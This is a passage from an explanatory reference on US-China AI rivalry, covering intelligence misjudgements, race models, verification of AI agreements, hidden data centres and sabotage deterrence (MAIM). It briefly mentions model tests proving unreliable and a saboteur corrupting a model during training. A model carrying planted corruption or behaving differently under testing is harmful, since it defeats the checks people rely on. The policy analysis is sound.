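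Research automation is the hardest of these things to check from outside, and it most affects whether a lead will grow. Each laboratory measures how much of its own research AI does and decides what to count. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much AI research speeds up as models improve has a similar weakness, since it relies on engineers' reports about their own work.

### From a test score to a war

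ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. War is less like these games than most activities are, because each side tries to make the other's methods fail. No one can tell from a score how many drones a country has or whether its officers trust their software.

Net assessment, the structured comparison of two sides' forces, is meant to fill this gap. The Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973. Analysts compare each side's weapons with what those weapons would have to defeat, so they would compare American tracking of mobile launchers with Chinese methods of hiding them, not American AI models with Chinese ones. They could ask how many launchers the United States would find in an hour with today's software, and how many with software twice as good. Better software might add a great deal if the search is limited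 by the number of people looking at pictures, but almost nothing if it is limited by cloud or a shortage of satellites.

Exercises can supply some of the numbers. Before an army relies on a new AI system to find an enemy's hidden launchers, it can test the system on its own launchers. The test also shows the army how well those launchers are hidden. But the enemy will use different decoys and roads, and may choose them to counter the system.

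War games, in which people play the leaders in a crisis, are better for studying decisions. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) mentions an Israeli game about a regional crisis in which the United States and Russia nearly clashed. One participant concluded that local cyber incidents can quickly lead to physical fighting when leaders are unprepared. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study that uses war games, such evidence is needed because, although experts largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives to use nuclear weapons, they cannot say how the technology is most likely to lead to a crisis.

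The organisers of a war game have to decide in advance whether an AI system works, so the game can't test that. But they can run the same crisis several times with different assumptions. If the players start to consider a first strike only when they believe that AI has found 95 per cent of the enemy's launchers, the government learns that it should estimate what share of the launchers AI can find.

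### Why the most important facts stay secret

States can reveal their nuclear weapons because an enemy can do little about them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with cyber operations, which rely on flaws the victim does not know about. If an attacker proves it has found a flaw, the victim will repair it. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

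Gartzke and Lindsay see this as a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Americans could not credibly promise to leave their fleet there. An AI system that located mobile launchers would create the same problem. If the United States showed China a map of China's launchers to prove that the system worked, China would move them.

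The victim may therefore continue to rely on a deterrent that no longer works. Gartzke and Lindsay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Cyber plus nuclear equals uh oh* (2017), explain why this makes a crisis more dangerous. The attacker stands firm because it believes it can neutralise the victim's weapons, and the victim stands firm because it expects fear of nuclear war to make the attacker back down. If the victim knew about the weakness, it might panic and use its weapons before losing them, but it might also compromise. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the secret weakness more dangerous than the known one.

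A government can look for such weaknesses in its own forces, but it cannot be sure of finding them all. In 1979 an American military review called the country's nuclear warning and communications systems "fragile". A 2015 audit still reported known gaps after decades of repairs.

Spies occasionally discover what the other side has found. An East German intelligence officer obtained supposedly American documents about CANOPY WING, a secret programme to cut off Soviet military communications just before an attack. Inspectors under an AI agreement are unlikely to discover this kind of thing, because no state would open its nuclear command system to people who might report its flaws to an enemy.

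Belfer Center's *Swaggering in Cyberspace* proposes that a state prove its skill by revealing one secret cyber tactic and sacrificing it. In a 2013 passage that Lawfare quotes, the strategist Martin Libicki gave the usual objection, that a specific demonstration makes the target look harder for the flaw. AI might weaken this objection, because a state whose models find new flaws every week would lose little by revealing one. But showing that it is good at finding flaws would not prove that the state can stop a rival's submarines from receiving their orders, which is what a government most needs to know.

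### The missile gap

The United States badly misjudged a rival's lead in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellites. That December, the CIA wrote in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the missile programme had "extremely high priority" in Soviet planning, and suggested that it might be a crash programme. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged fear of a Soviet lead by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact.

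| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main American forecast, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| US Air Force forecast | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

These forecasts concerned America's ability to retaliate. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, the Soviet Union would be able to severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo by about mid-1961 under the highest forecast, and by the end of that year under the middle one.

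The analysts correctly judged that the missile worked, and they saw that the Soviets kept testing it. But the missile was clumsy, needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design, a decision the Americans did not know about. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI if they judged what a rival's army had done with its models by how good the models were.

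Some CIA officers had doubts, because they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they could find no signs of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the search had missed the evidence. Neither side could prove its case, because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The search was also dangerous, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites.

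Satellites began to settle the argument later that year. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate, put the number of long-range launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. The estimate also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so the danger to America's allies was real.

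Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the apparent Soviet success led Washington to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The United States already had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, against the Soviet Union's four, and over 1,000 by 1965 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). Washington would probably have built many of these missiles anyway, so the mistake does not account for their whole cost.

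### How much should a warning sign change a government's mind?

Governments seldom have a source as good as Penkovsky. They usually have to judge from ambiguous signs, and Bayes' rule shows how much each sign should change their estimate:

**odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the lead is decisive ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)**

As a made-up example, suppose that a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival's lead is decisive. It then sees a sign, such as a sudden reorganisation of the rival's missile forces, that would appear 80 per cent of the time if the lead were decisive and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. The new probability is

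(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 per cent

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the estimate to about 46 per cent. A government that started at 20 per cent would reach 50 per cent after one sign and 80 per cent after two. Officials who see the same evidence can therefore still disagree, as the Air Force and the CIA did, without any of them reasoning badly.

The second sign counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If two intelligence reports rely on the same speech by Khrushchev, the government has only one sign, and its estimate should stay at 17 per cent. The speech was also weak evidence, because he had reason to boast whether or not he had the missiles. If a boast is 90 per cent likely when the lead is decisive and 80 per cent likely when it isn't, a boast raises the probability of a decisive lead only from 5 to 5.6 per cent.

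Seeing no sign of a breakthrough is weak evidence against one when the rival can hide its work. Suppose a secret breakthrough would produce a visible sign only 10 per cent of the time, and a similar sign would appear 2 per cent of the time without one. A government that initially put the probability of a breakthrough at 5 per cent, and then saw no sign, should lower it only to 4.6 per cent. The absence of construction workers in 1960 was better evidence, because half a million people would have been very hard to hide.

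How high the probability has to be before a government refuses an agreement depends on the cost of each mistake. If it wrongly believes that the lead is decisive, it gives up an agreement that would have been safe, pays for a race and may frighten its rival. If it wrongly believes that the lead is not decisive, it may sign and lose its independence. Suppose that the first mistake costs F and the second costs M, and that the rival would certainly cheat. The government should refuse if the probability is above

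F ÷ (F + M)

If M is four times F, the threshold is 20 per cent, so one sign in the example is not enough, but two are. If M is 20 times F, the threshold is just under 5 per cent, and the government should refuse before it has seen any sign. Someone who thinks losing a treaty would do little harm will therefore refuse on hardly any evidence, while someone who fears the race itself will set F much higher and want better evidence. The two could argue about Chinese capabilities without discovering that they disagree about how harmful a race would be.

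### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when rivals learn more about each other. Two states race to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI. Each chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down but makes a disaster less likely. A disaster would hurt both states equally. State 1 wins the race with probability

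e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance, meaning capability minus what they spend on safety, and m is how decisive the race is. A race is decisive in this sense if a small lead almost guarantees winning it, whether or not the winner could then win a war. If state 1 leads by 0.2, its chance of winning the race is 55 per cent when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

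More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. The effect of knowing each other's capabilities depends on how close the states are. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are nearly level, both cut back on safety to get ahead. Overall, in the model, this knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

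The danger of a close race is clearest when decisiveness is unlimited, meaning that the better performer always wins. The leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is then its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.09.

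In this model, states take at least as much risk, and often more, when they know even their own capability, because they can then tell whether cutting corners would help them win. The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. This would probably be true of an AI race, since both countries would be running dangerous systems before either had won.

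Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race in which states hide their capabilities. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would give up if they thought they were far behind. But he never showed them the missiles, and they raced harder. For a race between two states that know they are close, they use the space race, in which the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it very well, because a hurried satellite launch carried little risk of a disaster that would harm both countries.

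The model suggests that governments should be careful about which facts they share. The best American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart, and American leaders talk as if a small lead would be decisive. If Chinese leaders think so too, an exact public comparison of these systems could make both countries rush. The model can't be used to decide whether to sign an agreement, because it includes no agreement that a state could break and its disaster is an accident rather than a conquest.

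Evidence that a lead of a few months cannot disarm a nuclear power should give both sides less reason to race. Gartzke and Lindsay want governments to be more open about their nuclear forces. China and the United States could each show, without revealing much that would help an attacker, that their own forces would survive an attack. But neither can show that it hasn't secretly found a way to disable the other's forces.

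## How soon could secret AI development be detected?

The United States and China have never inspected each other's AI programmes, so nobody can say from experience how long secret development would go undetected. This would depend mostly on where the cheating took place. In a data centre that they already monitored, inspectors might notice a forbidden training run within hours or days. A hidden data centre might escape them for months or years, and they might never learn of a small team that had found a better algorithm.

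### What inspectors could see

Large AI models need a lot of specialised equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to the data centres that buy them, and compare the makers' sales with the owners' records. Older chips would be harder to track, because millions already exist and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of their locations.

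Satellites can spot a new data centre and its power supply, but they are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers. They may not distinguish it from a factory, though its cooling equipment is a clue. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction probably contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, although they think searching might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Operators could also keep records of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the unfinished model, for inspectors to check later.

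Other kinds of progress leave much less visible evidence. A better training algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics and some small experiments. A thief can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, by copying a file, which leaves the original in place.

Military use of a permitted model is hard to recognise, even with monitoring inside the computer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a model that searches software for flaws, which helps both a network's defenders and its attackers. They doubt that a chip could detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

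### From counting chips to checking their work

Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. Most of the methods they describe would need years of further research, and they made their rough estimates of how long in late 2024. But they think a government can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

Inspectors would start by locating the chips. Each government would declare its data centres and list the chips in them, and inspectors would check a random sample in person. Cameras and guarded exits would then show whether any chips left. Scher and Thiergart think the counting could begin within a year, but a government would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable sites. Chips could instead report their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world, since a slower answer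 suggests a more distant chip. This method would take two to four years to prepare, and a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

The next step is to exclude computers that could contribute little to a large training run, such as most home computers. Small data centres are harder to exclude, because engineers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand AI chips.

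For the remaining chips, the operator would have to account for their time. If a site's chips could have worked for a million hours in a month, and inspectors can confirm what they did for 950,000 of them, the operator has to show that 50,000 hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to confirm what the chips did:

- Inspectors could repeat short segments of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the operator's records. This needs one to five years of preparation, and both sides would have to believe that the trusted site did not leak. It also leaves a gap, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An operator could blame repetition for work that was really part of a secret run.
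- Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Chips training a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer users' questions by itself. This could be ready within a year and would not require access to any code. It could obstruct permitted work with video, and it would fail if engineers found ways to train with much less communication.
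- Inspectors could read the code once, record how much power the chips draw while running it, and afterwards monitor only the power. They would come back if the pattern changed. This might take up to two years to prepare.
- Inspectors could simply read all the code. That needs hardly any new technology, but few governments would allow it.

A government might also want to test its rival's models directly. A secure area inside a chip could run tests approved by both sides, keep the model's weights hidden, and confirm that the tested model was the one in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government, and the tests are unreliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

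Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be effective, although an insider may not come forward for many years, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that relies on many of these methods, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and groups of chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to keep them in a monitored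 facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The times in the table assume that 16 H100s run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 5 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over 6 months |

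The limit on unmonitored chips makes training a banned model from scratch very slow, as Scher and colleagues intend, but it gives less protection against further training of an existing model.

These limits would ban new training runs as large as those behind two models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues set the limits this low partly because algorithms keep improving. On the trend they cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. They would therefore also restrict some AI research and check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it, mainly through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

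The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, but Article III, read on its own, seems to let the United States and China each veto inspections of their own territory. It gives the power to approve inspections to a council that initially has only those two members, and it requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. A government whose request was vetoed would have to rely on its spies and satellites, whose work the draft explicitly supports.

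### A hidden data centre

An example worked out for this reference, not taken from any source, shows how long a cheater might need. Suppose that a government hides 10,000 H100-class chips, which would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price. Each can perform 989 trillion FLOP a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site's output in 100 days is

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

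If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 15 megawatts.

The hidden site would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but by Nitze's standard the violation matters only once it is militarily significant. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The hidden site would need about four years to match that. A site with 100,000 chips would need about five months, but it would draw 150 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart think a search might find data centres half that size.

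Better algorithms or stolen weights would shorten these times a great deal.

| What the cheater has | FLOP needed | 10,000 chips (15 MW) | 100,000 chips (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms as good as Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 5 months |
| Algorithms one year better | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| Algorithms two years better | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 months | 16 days |
| Stolen weights, with a tenth of Grok 4's compute for further training | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 months | 15 days |

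Grok 4 is already more than a year old, so if the threefold yearly trend has held, the smaller site could now match it in about 16 months rather than four years. When Grok 4 was new, a cheater with 10,000 chips would have finished sooner by leaving them idle for two years and then starting with improved algorithms, which would have taken about two years and five months in total. Waiting helps only if somebody keeps improving the algorithms, so an agreement that slowed open research would also slow a hidden site that depended on it. Getting ahead of the best models of late 2026 would take more computing than matching Grok 4.

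A thief who only wants to use a stolen model doesn't need a training run, so methods for detecting large runs would miss the theft. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose keeping model weights in very secure data centres and monitoring those centres closely.

The longer a site has to stay hidden, the more likely someone is to find it. Suppose, again for illustration, that spies, satellites and informers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the 10,000-chip site. It would have a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden for five months (0.95⁵), but only a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden for the four years its training run would take (0.95⁴⁸). The 100,000-chip site could finish the same run in five months. It would be more likely to finish undetected unless the searchers' chance of finding it each month were about 40 per cent or higher, eight times their chance with the smaller site.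 This leaves out construction, which would probably take longer at the larger site and give satellites more to photograph. Even so, a government that wants to cheat may do better to build a large site and finish quickly.

### Chips that report on themselves

Detection could be much faster if the chips reported what they were doing. Aarne and Petrie examine proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In one version, manufacturers would put a secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could observe the chip's work and report whether it followed the rules, without revealing the code.

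It could also block forbidden work, but Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable. If one side secretly found a way around the blocks, its rival would still be restricted by them.

Aarne and Petrie argue that near-real-time reports would leave a cheater little time to gain a lead. Its rival would see the violation, or see the reports stop, and could immediately abandon its own restrictions. To win, the cheater would have to do something decisive extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which Aarne and Petrie do not find particularly plausible at present. This seems right for the chips that report, because the cheater would probably need days or weeks even in cyber operations, the fastest route from a better model to military power.

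However, the claim depends on both sides trusting the design, and each would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency of having done this to two encryption standards. One remedy is for each side to supply its own processor and for the device to lock unless the two processors' outputs match.

Observers would also have to watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they test one in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would almost certainly catch a batch of 10,000. A cheater trying to equip a large site would therefore run a high risk of being caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and observers would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

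Even honestly made devices would need a registry and random inspections for tampering, at least at first. Governments would also have to find the AI chips that lack the technology, then register them or fit them with it. Aarne and Petrie admit that it would be very difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists, because a government could make its companies falsify their records, or report chips as lost and send them to a hidden site.

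They hope to reduce the missing computing power to a marginal amount. If they succeed, flexHEGs would make hidden sites smaller and slower, but would not reveal them any sooner. The technology also could not support an agreement signed tomorrow. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the version with a separate processor would take one or two years to develop, and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

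### What an inspection gives away

An inspection that proves a state is complying may also weaken it by exposing its secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley recounts how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. The inspecting state wants enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the inspected state will refuse any access that would help an enemy defeat it in a later war. They can agree only if some level of access satisfies both, and there may be no such level.

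Checking compliance without exposing other secrets is easier for missile silos, which satellites can count from a distance. It is harder for biological weapons, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI data centres fall in between. They are large and visible, but companies, scientists and armed forces may share the same chips. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

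American and Soviet negotiators faced this trade-off in early 1963, when they were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. More visits would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than scientific calculations, of how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

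Daley's main argument is that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose inspectors get better software for analysing a data centre's reports. They are more likely to spot a forbidden training run, but they can also learn more about a laboratory's plans and weaknesses from the same reports, including old ones they have stored. The inspected state responds by sharing less. This makes it harder to tell whether the state is complying, so opponents of the agreement demand stricter inspections, which revive the fear of spying.

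This cycle is plausible, but some methods would contribute to it much more than others. Repeating part of a training run puts a laboratory's most valuable secrets at risk if the trusted data centre leaks. Limiting the connections between groups of chips exposes far less, because inspectors look at hardware and never see the code. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors took away. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work across a whole agreement and against a hostile government.

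### Is Sacks right that nobody can verify an AI agreement?

David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, thinks it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry.

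If China declared its large data centres and admitted inspectors, they could count the chips and limit the connections between them, mostly with existing technology. It therefore goes too far to say that no commitment could be verified. Jeremie Harris's narrower claim, that nobody can yet confirm with confidence that China has stopped AI development, is easier to defend, because China could have a hidden site.

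The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) makes the more careful objection that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. That is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could cap what AI can do. But inspectors can check two of the inputs NIPP lists, by counting chips and visiting factories.

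Sacks has a stronger case on promises not to improve algorithms, steal weights or put permitted models to military use, because inspectors can't reliably check these. He also said that China had already rejected a slowdown. If so, the immediate obstacle is that China does not want the deal, and as Daley points out, verification can't create an interest in restraint.

His contrast with the Cold War overstates how easy verification was then. In 1963 the United States could not reliably detect every Soviet underground test either, so it signed a treaty that did not cover them.

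## What could a state do after it detects cheating?

Detecting cheating does not by itself stop it. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the American government's arms control agency, argued in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In January 1961, while American officials were arguing over how to detect secret Soviet tests under a proposed ban on nuclear testing, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?". Iklé thought that a government tempted to cheat would consider whether it could discourage, dodge or absorb the response, as well as whether it would be caught.

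*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response to cheating. Restorative measures bring back the balance that existed before the agreement, while punitive ones leave the cheater worse off. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a cheater that gains if it goes undetected and loses nothing if it is caught can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

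Some simple algebra shows how much a punishment has to hurt. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G if no response follows and a loss P if one does, and that the chance of a response is q. Cheating does not pay if

q × P > (1 − q) × G

Here q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the victim then acts. If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations and the victim always acts, a penalty slightly larger than a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the victim acts only half the time, q falls to 45 per cent and the penalty has to exceed about 1.2 times the gain. Measures that only undo the gain impose no penalty (P = 0), so a state can expect to gain from cheating unless a response is certain. With AI, the penalty also has to come before the cheater has a decisive lead, because after that the cheater can prevent the victim from imposing it.

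A state that detects cheating has several reasons not to act. Iklé thought an injured government might not want to endanger long-term policies that mattered more to it than one violation. Acting would also require what he called a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting a more dangerous competition. He expected little help from world opinion because people forget quickly. Roberts adds that allies may not believe the evidence, and that arguing about it is more convenient than joining in a punishment. In the 1980s Washington alleged that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many friendly governments concluded that they could not rely on American evidence.

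### Choosing a response

No state has yet had to respond to a breach of an AI agreement, so the entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Response | How soon it takes effect | Can the state undo it? | Risk of war | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming its own AI development | Days to begin, months or years to matter | Yes, if the agreement survives | Low | The cheater keeps its head start |
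| Cutting off chips or trade | Months to years | Yes | Low to moderate | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Sabotage, by cyberattack or secret agents | Hours to months, if the state has prepared | Only in part | Moderate to high | It may fail, and it gives away the method |
| Military threats or attack | Threats at once, an attack within days | Threats yes, an attack no | Very high between nuclear powers | It cannot reach a site nobody has found |

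Resuming development is the safest response and the easiest to threaten convincingly, since a state can do it without help. But it can only restore the state's position, and whether it does so in time depends on how much of its workforce and computing power the state has kept ready.

Cutting off chips could punish a cheater, but other countries would have to cooperate, because several of them make essential equipment. Roberts notes that states seldom help to punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to take away. An agreement that relaxed those controls would give Washington something to withdraw later, but Washington would be supplying a possible cheater in the meantime.

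The record of economic pressure is mixed. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision to accept a nuclear deal in the 1990s, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted they would work at all without military measures behind them.

Washington got more from the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar. It refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and Moscow, which wanted the treaty, agreed to dismantle it. A state that believes AI will decide its future might not give up a secret AI programme for any other deal.

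### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival's AI programme by force is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Summarising the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that it would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger its survival. They argue that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable form of deterrence.

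MAIM could restrain two states that have signed no treaty, or it could enforce an agreement between them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the version without a treaty and assumes that the United States is ahead. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did attack, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney finds the strategic logic strong and still thinks that MAIM will probably not happen.

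A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Delaney is more optimistic about observation because he doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out and expects even a rapid acceleration of AI research to last for months or years. But a spy who learns what a laboratory is building may still not know what the system will be able to do. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch the decisive project closely and still misjudge it.

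Sabotage also has to cause a long enough delay. Much of the world's AI computing power now sits in a few very large sites, which makes it easier to damage. A state that expected attacks could move its chips underground or spread its training runs across many places, though this would take time and money. The saboteur might also corrupt a model during training, or merely claim to have, and leave the owner afraid to use it in a war. But an attacker can't count on using the same method twice, because a laboratory that discovers the attack will try to fix the flaw that allowed it.

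Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible, given what either country could hit without nuclear weapons. This objection is much stronger against a threat to stop a national AI programme than against a threat to delay it, and a six-month delay would remove most of a seven-month lead.

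Other critics think the threat is too vague. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* object that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and the leading state can keep each step too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know which intrusion into NATO airspace would get one of its aircraft shot down, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that none would. A state could also begin with small attacks to show where its limits are.

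An agreement would largely solve this problem by defining a violation. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty, for example, would count any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP as a violation, whoever carried it out. According to MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the ban. That threat might be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean bombing a nuclear power.

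MAIM therefore depends on the attacks staying limited, which is its weakest premise. States already tolerate much hacking, but a missile strike on another great power's territory would break with decades of practice. Delaney expects the victim to be more willing to back down if the attacker also restrains its own AI programme, because the attack then looks less like an attempt to win the race. That restraint is hard to arrange without something like an agreement. He also suggests that governments that prefer MAIM to a race should put data centres in remote places and keep their computer security below the highest level, so that a rival could spy on them and damage them without killing many people. But the weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

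### The trap in a decisive prize

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if it arrived too suddenly for others to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. In that case, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have to attack before it was finished.

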